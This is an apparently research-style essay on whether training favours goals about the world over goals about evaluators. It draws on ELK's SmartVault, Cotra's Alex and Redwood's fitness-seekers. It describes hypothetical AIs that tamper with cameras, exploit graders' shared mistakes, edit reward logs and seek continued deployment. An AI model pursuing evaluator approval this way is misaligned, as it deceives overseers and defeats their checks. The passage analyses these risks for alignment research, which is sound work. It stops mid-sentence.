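# Can inductive bias stop the measurement regress? Goals about the world versus goals about evaluators

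## What is the measurement regress, and where does inductive bias enter?

The measurement regress is an argument about the goals that AI systems learn in training. It comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Developers train a system by scoring its behaviour, and every score comes from some measurement, such as a person's rating, a set of automated tests or a camera feed. The measurement is only a proxy for what the developers want, so a system with excellent scores may be pursuing either the intended outcome or just a good measurement. If the developers add a better check to tell these apart, the system may be aiming only to pass that check, and the same problem applies to any check they add next.

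Some replies rely on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning process to prefer one solution over another when both fit the training data equally well. On this view, training tends towards simple goals, and a goal about the world is simpler than a goal about a growing number of graders, audits and appeals. Critics answer that a model trained to imitate people can already predict what a grader will say, so aiming at the grader requires almost nothing extra. Both claims are quantitative, and a concrete case makes them easier to compare.

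### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond with sensors and actuators. An AI operates the actuators. It uses a learned predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate predicted footage, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage gets the highest predicted rating.

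Some of those action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or put a screen in front of the camera, so that both the footage and the rating look perfect.

A *world goal* is a goal whose success depends on the state of the world, whatever any check reports. Here, the world goal is for the diamond to be in the vault. An *evaluator goal* is a goal whose success depends on the verdict or score the evaluation gives, such as getting the people watching to conclude that the diamond is in the vault. As long as the watchers can spot every attempt at tampering during training, both goals lead to the same actions and the same training score. Once the AI can fool the watchers, the two goals can lead to different actions.

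More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues wanted another solution, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any number of cameras, and partly because they disliked having to install sensors forever to protect the diamond from its own security system. They proposed asking the AI instead. If the predictor can forecast what a tampered camera will show, then the tampering must be represented somewhere in its *world model*, the part of a system that represents how things are and predicts what will happen. So they imagined adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Humans would train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it kept answering truthfully in the hard ones.

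To see what such training might produce, they modelled both the predictor and the human as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing what depends on what. The human's net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. A *direct translator* is a reporter that translates the answer from the predictor's world model into human terms. It finds the diamond among the points and sets the human's variable to match. A *human simulator* is a reporter that uses only the footage and the actions, and reports what a human would believe after seeing them.

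On easy cases the answers are identical, so the training loss (the measure of error) is too. If the human labellers make mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and gets a lower loss, but the problem exists even with perfect labels. On hard cases, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe whenever the footage would convince a human that it is.

A reporter answers questions and need not have goals of its own, so the example applies to goals by analogy. The analogy is close because a search for plans that the reporter will describe as safe again favours camera tampering if the reporter is a human simulator.

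### Three attempts at better labels

An obvious remedy is to find training cases where the watchers would be wrong but somebody else knows the truth, and to grade the reporter against the truth. Christiano and colleagues tried several versions of this, and for each one they looked for a bad reporter that would still get a perfect score.

Somebody who plans the tampering knows about it, so one way to get correct labels is to have a trusted human operate the vault, try to fool other humans, and then label the footage. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no trace of them, and concludes that nothing happened. Training now penalizes a reporter that simulates this observer. A stronger simulator, which does the best inference it can with human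 concepts, avoids this penalty because it in effect checks all hundred weaknesses and catches number 9. It errs only when the predictor itself missed the tampering, and the direct translator errs then too, so no training example favours the direct translator. If the AI later finds an attack that relies on a fact about transistors no human knows, the stronger simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

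Perhaps humans could learn the fact about transistors. AI assistants might do the science and explain it, and the operator could then label cases that use the new knowledge. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants would be honest. They object that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far fewer resources than any process that has to produce explanations. For example, a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less to train than a system that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. Since they want a method that needs only slightly more resources than ordinary training, there will be a limit to how much humans can come to understand. The reporter that survives simulates a human who has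 learned everything possible within that limit.

The last proposal, *imitative generalization*, no longer relies on explanation. An automated search, using as much computation as the AI's training did, looks for the change to the human's own Bayes net that would let humans predict the footage best, and the humans adopt the result. The proposal assumes that this closes the gap in knowledge between the humans and the AI. But the best-predicting net may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", in which case the humans could predict the footage very well but label nothing except the observations themselves. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing over the code that runs our universe. People might work out within a few years which parts of the code correspond to diamonds, but Christiano and colleagues wanted a way to recognise the right correspondence in any net, and they did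 not have one. A naive search for a reporter could again find a human simulator.

They concluded that better data would not be enough and that training needs "some kind of regularizer or inductive bias to ensure we learn the direct translator". A regularizer is an extra term in the training objective that penalises some property of a solution, such as its size, separately from how well it fits the data. They proposed several, including penalties on slow computation and on reliance on variables that the predictor computes late, but found problems with those too.

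All of this is worst-case reasoning. Under the rules Christiano and colleagues set themselves, a strategy fails as soon as someone describes one conceivable case in which it goes wrong, however unlikely. The sequence therefore gives good reason to think that labelling schemes of these kinds cannot guarantee a direct translator. It does not show how often training would produce a human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious which of the two gradient descent would find.

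### Graders above graders

In *Appendices*, the supplement to an essay on AI takeover, Cotra (2022) applies the regress to Alex, a hypothetical AI agent. Magma, a hypothetical company, trains Alex with human feedback on a wide range of tasks.

Magma might have Alex talk with third graders while sixth graders score its honesty, then move both groups up three grades at a time until twelfth graders are scoring. The aim would be to teach Alex that somebody better informed is always checking, so plain honesty is the safe policy. Cotra argues that whether this works depends on how much Alex understands about its situation. Magma cannot supply ever better graders without end, so for any given episode there is some best-informed group that it could plausibly employ, and Alex can act as if that group were always grading. Alex would then gain nothing by fooling a third grader, but it would still gain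 by exploiting mistakes that the best graders share. In Cotra's example, if the Catholic Church of the 1400s had trained Alex with the most brilliant scholars of the age as graders, complete honesty would still not have earned the highest score.

Cotra gives a similar reply to the idea of correcting old scores. Suppose auditors discover that Alex deceived a grader last month, and they overwrite the reward for that episode with a large negative number. Cotra expects Alex to learn to avoid such acts where humans might plausibly find out later, and so to maximise the reward that remains "after all rewrites and revisions are over". In a footnote, Cotra adds that an AI with quite different long-run aims would have reason to pursue the same number, because a high final score makes it more likely that the future contains more models like it. Because the scores are stored on computers, Alex might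 also edit the logs that graders read, or rewire the thumbs-down button to record a thumbs-up, though Cotra considers this more speculative.

The *evaluator stack* is the set of graders, tests, audits and later revisions that together produce the final verdict on an action. Christiano and colleagues and Cotra both consider adding layers to this stack. In Christiano and colleagues' vault example, the bad solution has to grow with the stack, simulating first an ordinary observer, then a tireless one, then one backed by an automated research programme. In Cotra's example, Alex's rule barely changes, because "satisfy whoever has the last word" covers a stack of twenty graders as well as a stack of two.

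Cotra wrote at the time that existing models lacked the creativity and the situational awareness (understanding that they are models in training) to behave like Alex. She offered the ladder as a conceptual argument, without experimental evidence.

### Where the data run out

The vault and the school have the same logical structure. Let E be the goal of getting the stack's approval and W the goal about the world. The training score is the stack's verdict, so E fits the scores perfectly. W fits them exactly as well as the stack's verdicts match the truth, so W can at best tie with E.

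A new check lets the training data rule out the goal of pleasing the old stack, provided the old and new stacks disagree on some training case. But the data cannot rule out the goal of pleasing the new stack, which the check created. So however many checks the stack has, some evaluator goal agrees with the world goal on every training case that the stack judges correctly. If two goals agree on every training case, the data cannot distinguish them, and inductive bias determines which one the model learns.

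This reasoning shows that the scores stop being informative at a certain point, but it gives no reason to favour the evaluator goal. People sometimes read it as also showing which goal training will produce from there, which would require some account of how likely each goal is.

The account most people reach for uses *description length*, the number of bits it takes to specify something, given what one has specified already. A *simplicity prior* is an inductive bias that halves a solution's prior probability for each extra bit of description length. Writing L(g) for the description length of a goal g:

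P(g) ∝ 2^(−L(g))

P(W | data) / P(E | data) = P(W) / P(E) = 2^(L(E) − L(W))

The lower line is Bayes' rule. Both goals explain the training scores equally well, so the likelihoods cancel and only the priors remain. If the evaluator goal takes ten more bits to specify than the world goal, the world goal is 1,024 times as probable. With a difference of one bit, it is only twice as probable, and if the evaluator goal is shorter, the evaluator goal is more probable. The formula compares the world goal with only one evaluator goal. If 1,024 different evaluator goals fit the data, each ten bits longer than the world goal, together they are as probable as the world goal.

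The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The simplicity prior comes from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, in which the most likely continuations of a sequence are, roughly, those that short computer programs can generate. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, stresses that simplicity is always relative to a way of describing things, just as probability is relative to a probability distribution. Defenders of the theory correctly reply that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes every length by at most a constant. But Sterkenburg points out that for any particular sequence, the difference in length between two languages can be arbitrarily large, so a description that is ten bits shorter than its rival in one language may be longer than that rival in another.

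Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a long report on whether AI systems would behave well in training as a way to gain power later, distinguishes several meanings of "simple". It could refer to the length of the code if the network's algorithm were rewritten in a language like Python. It could also refer to the number of parameters the network uses for the job, which Carlsmith prefers because training has to allocate parameters. Or "simpler" could just mean "more probable", in which case appealing to simplicity explains nothing. Carlsmith also argues that the relevant measure is how much complexity a goal adds once the model has a good world model. A system that already has the concepts of a diamond and a grader does not have to learn them again when it acquires goals about them.

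### Do networks favour simple functions?

There is good evidence that small networks are biased toward simple functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) randomly set the parameters of a ten-layer network with seven binary inputs a hundred million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function fell exponentially as its complexity rose. Seven binary inputs allow 128 input patterns and therefore about 3 × 10^38 possible functions, nearly all of them patternless, so simple functions would almost never have appeared if random settings were spread evenly over the functions. The length of the shortest program for a function is uncomputable, so the paper estimates complexity with a measure based on data compression.

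They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 patterns and tested them on the other 64. Around 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly but disagree about the rest. This is a small example of the regress, since only the prior can favour one function over another when both fit all the data. A learner that picked evenly among the fitting functions did no better than chance on the unseen half. The trained networks did much better, as long as the target function was simple. I think the most persuasive evidence came from an intervention. When the team weakened the bias towards simplicity by starting the networks from a wider spread of weights, performance on simple targets dropped sharply. Networks that learned to classify handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar pattern.

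The bias in these experiments was only just strong enough. The number of functions doubles with each added bit of complexity, so a prior that halves with each bit exactly cancels the growth. If the prior were slightly weaker, complex functions would outweigh simple ones because there are so many more of them.

It is less clear how much of the preference comes from the network's architecture and how much from the training procedure. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) found that stochastic gradient descent, the standard form of gradient descent, arrives at a given function about as often as random sampling of parameters would. But *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared the two methods on training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images and found that the advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the set grew. So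 the optimiser adds a bias of its own when there is little data, but the architecture accounts for most of the preference when there is more.

There is also a theoretical link between simplicity and weight decay, which developers routinely use to pull a network's weights towards zero. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved for one idealised class of networks that the size of the smallest weights able to compute a function tracks the length of the shortest program for it, up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem covers only the solution with the smallest weights, and ordinary training may well stop at a different one.

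A preference for simple functions can also work against the designers. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, and coloured the digits so that colour gave an easy but unreliable clue. Their theory adds the bits needed to describe a rule to the bits needed to correct its errors on all the training examples. The crude colour rule has the smaller total when there are few examples, but its errors add up as examples increase, until the longer rule about shape has the smaller total. The networks switched features along the trajectory the theory predicted. The bits saved by describing a simpler rule stay fixed, while a difference in fit grows with every example. This will matter once evaluators make mistakes.

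None of these experiments is about goals. A Boolean function has a table of outputs that one can compress, but we have nothing as easy to compress for a goal inside a large model. Mingard and colleagues expect that models of the GPT-4 class owe much of their success to biases from the optimiser that go beyond the simplicity they measured. Applying the finding to the goals of large AI agents is reasonable, but only as a working guess.

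### Simple, fast and early

People who argue from simplicity often have in mind one of two other properties, speed and early arrival. A solution is faster if it needs less computation each time it runs. An atom-level model of a room can have a very short description, because every atom obeys the same few laws, and still take an enormous amount of computation to run. Christiano and colleagues use a similar example to show that a predictor can be both simple and huge. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the original report, discusses cases in which the human simulator is both much simpler and much faster than the direct translator. In Carlsmith's report, there is a trade-off between simplicity and speed. An AI that behaves well only to gain power later might have a simpler goal, but it has to do extra reasoning to get from that goal to good behaviour, and Carlsmith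 guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal.

Early arrival is about the order in which training finds solutions, and the simple one often does come first. Networks tend to learn functions of increasing complexity, beginning with roughly linear ones, according to research reviewed in *Sometimes less is more* (2026). *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, typically learn interactions among a few inputs before interactions among many. Grokking, which Musat discusses, is one exception. A network first memorises its training examples and only much later, under weight decay and with no new data, finds the general rule, which is a shorter description than the memorised table.

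The order in which goals form could matter a lot. A world goal that forms early might persist even if an evaluator goal would be shorter, or later training might replace it. Cotra considers the hopeful case, in which Alex learns early in training that clever tricks are bad and never unlearns it. She doubts this would happen, partly because a model that has read a great deal about machine learning may understand reward before this phase of training begins.

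### What a successful reply has to show

For inductive bias to stop the regress, training must actually favor the world goal in large models. If it does so by favoring shorter goals, the length that matters is length in the model's own terms. "Keep the diamond in the vault" is shorter in English than "get the final approval of everyone who may ever review the footage", but it may not be shorter in the model's terms. The preference must also be strong enough to outweigh the number of rival evaluator goals and any advantage they have in fitting the scores.

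The inductive bias must also not weaken as the stack of evaluators grows. If the evaluator goal is to satisfy whoever makes the final judgment, adding an auditor may not lengthen the goal's description at all, though a designer may hope it adds the bits needed to describe that auditor.

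## Does a taller stack of evaluators make the evaluator goal more complex?

There are good reasons to hope that adding evaluators makes the evaluator goal more complex. Suppose a company trains a coding agent, scoring it at first with automated tests, and later adds a human reviewer, a second AI model that reads the code, a security audit, and a monthly review that can overturn old scores. The goal of writing working software stays the same. But an agent that aims for a high score now has to account for five sources of judgement, each with its own blind spots, and for the rules about which one prevails when they disagree.

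If training favours goals with short descriptions, the company could steer it towards the world goal by adding layers of evaluators. Each layer would lengthen the description of the evaluator goal but not that of the world goal. With enough layers, the world goal would have the shorter description, and each further layer would increase the difference.

### Evaluators as large as the system they judge

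Paul Christiano, first author of the SmartVault report, made a version of this argument in a 2021 proposal for training models to answer questions honestly. The proposal produces the training answers in two ways. In the simple process, a person at the scene says what is happening. In the complex process, people collect camera footage, the answers of many witnesses and records from computer programs, and work out the best answer with help from AI systems. Most of the training questions are ones that the person at the scene gets right. The developers add perhaps a tenth as many where the complex process has revealed a mistake by that person.

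Training rejects a model that predicts the person at the scene, because it gets the added questions wrong. A model that predicts the complex process and one that answers truthfully both get them right. Christiano hoped that predicting the complex process would at least be hard. The AI systems that help with the labelling may be as large as the model in training, which would then have no room to simulate them fully. It would need a shortcut, such as working out the equilibrium of a game among several models like itself (a set of answers where none of them would gain by changing its own). As an illustration, Christiano supposed that a model needs 1,000 bits to predict the person at the scene and 2,000 to predict the complex process.

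Christiano had doubts about this. He thought the shortcut might not take many bits, and that predicting even one witness efficiently might already require similar shortcuts, in which case the complex process would add little. The truthful model took 10,000 bits in the same illustration, so the proposal also needed a separate way to make up the difference. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up that grew out of work with Christiano, identifies many problems with the proposal and ways to patch some.

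AI assistants may also add less to the evaluator goal's description length than their size suggests. Training separate large assistants is expensive, so developers have reason to let the assistants share most of their parameters with the model in training. Description length counts only what the model doesn't already contain, so the shared parameters would not add to it. The complexity of the human part of the process may also be limited, since what people can work out with good assistants is complicated but need not become more so each time developers enlarge the model.

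It is easier to build an evaluator that takes ever longer to simulate than one that takes ever more bits to describe. Developers need labels of this quality for only a small share of the training examples, so they can spend far more computation on judging one answer than the model spends on producing it.

### Three ways to store the goal

How the network stores the evaluator goal determines whether adding an evaluator makes that goal more complex. Suppose, for illustration, that the world goal takes 10,000 bits and a description of each evaluator takes 1,000 bits, counting only what the model has to add to its existing knowledge. An eleventh evaluator could then add either 1,000 bits or nothing to the evaluator goal.

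The network might store the goal *by contents*, with a description of each evaluator and what satisfies it. For a stack of n layers, the evaluator goal then takes 1,000 × n bits, so it is as long as the world goal at ten layers and longer beyond that. The simplicity prior shifts abruptly, from favouring the evaluator goal by a factor of 2^1,000 at nine layers to favouring the world goal by the same factor at eleven.

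The network might instead store the goal *by role*, as something like "get the highest final score on record". This description identifies the score by its place in the training process, without mentioning who produces it. If the description takes 1,000 bits, the same as describing one evaluator, it still takes 1,000 bits when the stack has twenty layers.

A third possibility is to store the evaluator goal *by exceptions*, as the truth plus the cases where the stack gets it wrong. This always takes more bits than the world goal, because it contains the world goal. If the exceptions take 4,000 bits with one evaluator, and each added layer catches enough mistakes to halve that figure, then adding two layers reduces the exceptions to 1,000 bits.

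| Layers in the stack | World goal | Evaluator goal by contents | Evaluator goal by role | Evaluator goal by exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 14,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 10,250 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | about 10,008 |
| 11 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 | about 10,004 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | just over 10,000 |

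Only the contents column behaves as the designer hopes, and even that column overstates the added complexity because it counts a full description of every evaluator. Human reviewers have a lot in common, so a network that already has a description of one needs only the differences to describe another. If the first layer took 1,000 bits and each later one only 100, the evaluator goal would not be as long as the world goal until the stack had 91 layers. Copies of a single grading model would add almost nothing. A new evaluator lengthens the goal only if it differs from the others in ways that affect its verdicts.

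The exceptions column moves the other way. The world goal always leads, but its lead shrinks as the stack improves. At ten layers the lead is about 8 bits, which makes the world goal a little over two hundred times as probable, and at twelve layers it is about 2 bits, or four times as probable. The lead shrinks because the two goals disagree about fewer cases, so the change matters less than it might seem to. But the remaining mistakes are the ones that no layer caught, and a system searching hard for a good verdict will tend to find them, so a few mistakes in training could still do a lot of damage later.

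A simplicity prior does not have to choose one encoding in advance. All three versions of the evaluator goal fit the training scores, so their probabilities add. Writing d(n) for the bits that the exceptions take with n layers:

P(evaluator goal) ∝ 2^(−1,000n) + 2^(−1,000) + 2^(−(10,000 + d(n)))

The shortest version of the evaluator goal contributes most of the sum. With two or more layers, the shortest is the role version, whose term does not depend on the number of layers, n. Adding more layers makes the contents version extremely improbable but barely changes the total.

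The stack-growth argument therefore needs a reason to think that the role encoding is unavailable to the network or takes more bits than the world goal, and the height of the stack doesn't provide one. Likewise, if the world goal took only 500 bits, it would be shorter than the role encoding at every height, and the extra layers would again not affect the comparison.

Christiano's proposal already contains the role encoding. Christiano wrote that a model might learn to predict its evaluators because it only has to point to whatever goes into the training set. If the developers replace the simple labelling process with the complex one, the same pointer still works. The figure of 2,000 bits applies only to a model that describes the complex process itself. A companion post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, makes the general point that whatever loss function the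 developers choose, "the policy could still be trying to game the loss function".

### What the role encoding leaves out

"Get the highest final score on record" is a short description of a goal, but it doesn't include the knowledge needed to achieve it, just as "pick the winning lottery numbers" doesn't tell anyone which numbers will win. An agent with this goal still has to work out what the reviewer, the auditor and the monthly review will conclude.

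That knowledge has to be somewhere in the network. The role encoding moves it from the goal to the world model, which saves bits only if the world model would contain it anyway. A language model learns a lot about human reviewers from ordinary text, but nothing about one company's unpublished audit procedure. If that information is useful only for satisfying the audit, training has to allocate parameters to it that a system with the world goal doesn't need, which adds back some of the thousand bits per layer. So the constant number of bits in the table holds only for a model that already knows its evaluators or can easily learn about them when it needs to, for instance by reading the company's documents.

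The height of the stack does affect how much computation prediction takes. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters in the vault for slow computation. A human simulator has to run through the human's whole chain of inference to answer a single question, while a direct translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. This reuse may become more valuable as the predictor grows, which would give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

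They found that the penalty helps only if the training cases force the human simulator into inference that takes a lot of computation and that the direct translator can avoid. An encrypted message in the footage, for example, would be very hard to decipher, but both reporters could fail to decipher it. If the inference needed in training is fairly easy, simulating the human takes a fixed amount of computation, while translating from a very large predictor may take more. Similarly, a stack of twenty evaluators adds to the agent's computation only when the agent has to work out what all twenty would say.

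An agent often won't have to simulate its evaluators. If it has learned over thousands of episodes that reviewers like clear code and passing tests, it can produce those out of habit. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that AIs that pursue reward can have most of their reasoning "cached", so that they behave as though they want reward without working out each time how to get it. But the essay also says that limits on computation make one such goal less plausible when each action is a single token, the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step.

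Network architecture imposes a harder limit. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a 2025 essay about which goals training strengthens, suggested that slowness counts against a pattern of thinking only if it lowers the reward. The reply was that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence in a single pass. A tall stack in which each evaluator reacts to the last might need too many steps. But a model that reasons in writing can spread the work over many passes, so the limit restricts quick judgements more than deliberate ones.

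If the stack is right 99 times in 100 and an agent cannot predict which case is the exception, the true answer is the most likely to win approval. An agent with an evaluator goal will then do what an agent with the world goal would do. Evaluators that are hard to simulate therefore improve the agent's behaviour, but they do not change its goal, and the behaviour will change once the agent learns to recognise an exception. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* similarly says the main near-term danger from such systems is that they try to perform well only in ways that somebody can check.

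### Which number is the reward?

The role encoding is less precise than it looked in the table, where it had a single row of identical numbers, because "the final score" could refer to several things. Suppose a rater likes an answer and presses a thumbs-up button. Software logs this as a 1, and the training code reads the 1 and adjusts the model's weights. A week later an auditor changes the logged score to −5, and the engineers undo the adjustment by restoring an earlier copy of the model.

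An agent trained this way might care about the rater's opinion, the stored number, the number after the audit, or the change to the weights. If it cares about the change to the weights, it is unclear whether a change that the engineers later reverse should count, or whether the earlier copy is the same agent. In nearly all episodes these distinctions make no difference, because a pleased rater leads to a high number, which leads to reinforcement. Training therefore gives the agent almost no information about which of these targets to care about.

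The different readings lead to different behaviour once the agent can interfere with the process. *The behavioral selection model* considers an AI whose goal is a high number in the log files. If the AI edits the log without affecting the reward that the training code uses, training doesn't reinforce the edit. If its best available option is to pass the tests, training reinforces its goal like any other goal that leads to passing them, because passing raises both the logged number and the reward. So how well training preserves this goal depends on whether the AI can edit the log.

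*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) also distinguishes wanting to be reinforced from wanting to do whatever the training process would reinforce if it were still running. The two goals can lead to different behavior after training ends, when no reinforcement is available, or if the AI can edit the code that does the scoring. Only the AI that wants to be reinforced has a reason to edit that code, because the other wants to do what the original process would have rewarded.

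One might take this ambiguity as a point against evaluator goals. If "reward" has no definite meaning, a network would need extra bits to settle on one. The extra bits are few, however, and they cancel. Choosing among four equally likely readings takes 2 bits, so each specific goal takes 1,002 bits instead of 1,000. There are now four of them, and their combined probability is

4 × 2^(−1,002) = 2^(−1,000)

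which is what the single vague goal had. If each reading were a simple concept in its own right and took only 1,000 bits, the total would rise to 2^(−998), and the evaluator goals would gain 2 bits as a group. Under a simplicity prior, then, the ambiguity counts against a forecast that the network will care about the logged number in particular. It leaves the chance of some evaluator goal where it was, or raises it slightly.

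World goals are ambiguous too. Christiano and colleagues contrast a thief who swaps the diamond for a fake with one who replaces its atoms, one at a time over many years, with other carbon atoms. The swap is plainly a robbery, but the slow replacement is a borderline case, and "keep the diamond in the vault" could refer to a goal that forbids it or one that allows it. If having nearby variants counts in favour of evaluator goals, it must also count in favour of world goals.

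### The family of fitness-seekers

Redwood Research's essay uses one name, *fitness-seeker*, for AIs with any of the nearby evaluator goals. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something very close to whatever causes its selection. "Selected" means that the AI's current way of thinking keeps influencing what it does once it is in use. Reward-seekers are one kind of fitness-seeker, and the essay argues that they have no special place among them. The reasons for expecting reward-seekers are that their goal is simple, applies in every context and needs no roundabout reasoning, but these reasons support several other goals equally well.

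The familiar reward-seeker wants a high reward for the current episode. The essay defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so an episode may not match a single conversation. If developers train a model to do a task and then reward it separately for finding mistakes in its own work, the task and the checking are different episodes.

Another member of the family cares about only one action at a time. In reinforcement learning (training by reward), what reinforces an action is usually its *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow it, often with later rewards counting for less:

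G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Language models typically get a single reward at the end of an episode. Without a discount, every action's return then equals the reward for the whole episode, so an AI that wants return for its current action behaves exactly like one that wants reward for the episode. When developers give rewards at several points, the two AIs can behave differently. According to the essay, the AI that cares about single actions may be the safer of the two, because one action leaves very little room for seizing control of anything.

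A *deployment influence-seeker* wants to be the AI that does the work after training, and will give up reward to achieve that. This goal can fit the training process slightly better than reward-seeking does. Some common training methods cap how far one update can change the probability of an action, usually at about 20 percent. Beyond the cap, a higher return brings no further reinforcement. Taking risks for an enormous return therefore makes an AI less likely to be selected, and an AI that aims at its own future influence avoids those risks.

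The essay's appendix adds some stranger variants. One is the goal of getting more reward than other attempts at the same task. Some training methods might encourage this because they score attempts against each other. Another is the goal that the developers never notice anything they would want to fix. A third variant is a model that thinks of itself as a helpful assistant, but that training has convinced that users want whatever earns reward. This model might behave better if somebody persuaded it that the user wanted something else.

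These variants matter when developers add a check to the stack to catch reward-seekers, such as an *honest test*. The developers put the AI in an isolated environment, truthfully offer it control of its own training process, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker that believes the offer should accept it, even if the developers will then decline to release it. An influence-seeker should refuse, because it would lose its place by accepting. If the developers then train against AIs that fail the test, they might end up with a reward-seeker that distrusts such offers, or with an influence-seeker.

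The new layer changes which evaluator goal fits best, but it does not clearly make that goal longer. The goal changes from "get a high score on this episode" to "do whatever keeps me in use", which covers both the honest test and any later audit whose result affects whether the developers keep the model. This weakens the stack-growth argument, although the objection is conceptual. The essay describes idealised AIs, assigns no bit counts, and predicts that real systems will have mixed motives.

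Redwood Research also gives a reason to doubt that these goals would last. Concepts such as reward, return and influence apply poorly outside the situations in which an AI learned them, so it is unclear what a reward-seeker would want if it completely controlled the reward process. The essay suggests that such goals are therefore less likely to remain central in more powerful AIs that consider a much wider range of actions. This is a better objection from ambiguity than the one about bits. But it concerns what happens to a goal when a capable AI reflects on it after training, and the AI's small long-term ambitions could replace the evaluator goal as easily as the designers' intended goal could.

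### Which encoding would a trained network use?

The role encoding requires a concept of one's own score. A small network that steers a character through a maze lacks that concept, so the role encoding is either unavailable to it or very complex. Large language models have probably already learned the concept from their training text.

For models like these, much depends on how varied the grading is. *The behavioral selection model* points out that developers might use only a few scoring methods, such as one fixed reward model and some sets of tests. A network could then earn top scores with a separate motive for each method, which amounts to storing the evaluator goal by contents. But training may introduce an environment that none of these motives fits. If the AI can tell which actions would score well there, training strengthens whatever more general motive leads to those actions. The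 essay compares this to how language models learn both particular passages and general patterns of text, and rely more on the general patterns as they get larger.

Cotra expects the same result if training is deliberately varied. Magma could have Alex talk with a Democrat while a Republican scores the conversation, and use many other unusual arrangements, in the hope that the graders' biases would cancel out. Cotra grants that the uncertainty might make Alex less manipulative in many episodes. But in such a varied programme, memorised rules would work less well, and working out how to get the most reward in the current episode would work better.

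If this is right, the reply from stack growth fails when there are many graders, which is where it is most needed. A network may well store a few fixed graders by their contents, because that takes few bits. Storing many graders of different kinds this way would take many bits, so training would push the network towards storing their role instead. Training would then be unlikely to produce the eleven-layer goal of 11,000 bits.

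That large models will use the role encoding is still only a prediction. Kokotajlo describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small network to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network went past it to the corner. "Go to the corner" and "get the cheese" had earned the same scores in training, and the network's inductive bias led it to learn the first, which nobody intended. Kokotajlo writes that the science of which goals networks find easy to learn is "still in its infancy", and that predicting them is more of an art, if it is even that.

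In the same document, Kokotajlo and two colleagues each forecast the goals of a hypothetical AI able to do the work of a research engineer. They disagreed widely on the chance that a desire for reinforcement would feature prominently in those goals, estimating 50, 5 and 20 percent. All three gave at least an 80 percent chance that the AI would pursue different goals in different contexts, so a single network might store some evaluators by their contents and others by their role.

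Behaviour could help to distinguish the encodings. Suppose developers replaced the final evaluator with one that has different and well-known tastes, told the model, and did no further training. A model that had stored the contents of its old evaluators would keep catering to them, and one that had stored the truth plus exceptions would keep making the old evaluators' mistakes. A model that had stored the role would start catering to the new evaluator.

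## How cheap is it to predict an evaluator for a model that already simulates people?

The goal "get the highest final score on record" is short only for a model that already knows a lot about whoever produces the score. Christiano argued in the two 2021 posts on training models to answer questions honestly that a capable model would have this knowledge anyway, because its world model has to represent people.

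Suppose developers train a model to answer questions about the near future, such as "Will Alice take the train home tonight?", from video of the past few days. People later find out what happened and write down the answers, and the model learns to match those answers. To do this well, it needs a world model that can predict Alice, and that world model can also predict the people who write the answers.

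A human simulator and a direct translator can share that world model, but each needs another component to turn it into answers. The human simulator's component only has to find what somebody will enter as the label. The direct translator's component has to connect the whole world model to language, including which arrangements of matter count as a train, a home or a journey. Christiano expected this to take far more information, because the meanings of words include many details that no short rule can generate.

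As in the vault example, the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only where the labellers are wrong. If the world model predicts that somebody will blackmail Alice tomorrow and that no labeller will notice, only the direct translator reports the blackmail.

The argument applies only when the model's task already requires predicting people. A system that learned to run a chemical plant from temperature and pressure readings might have no model of people for a human simulator to reuse, so the simulator would have to build one. A language model's task meets the condition almost by definition, because the model learns by predicting what people write.

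### Nine thousand bits

In Christiano's illustration, the 1,000 bits for predicting the person at the scene and the 10,000 for answering truthfully come on top of a world model of a trillion bits. Writing N for the trillion bits, a pure simplicity prior gives

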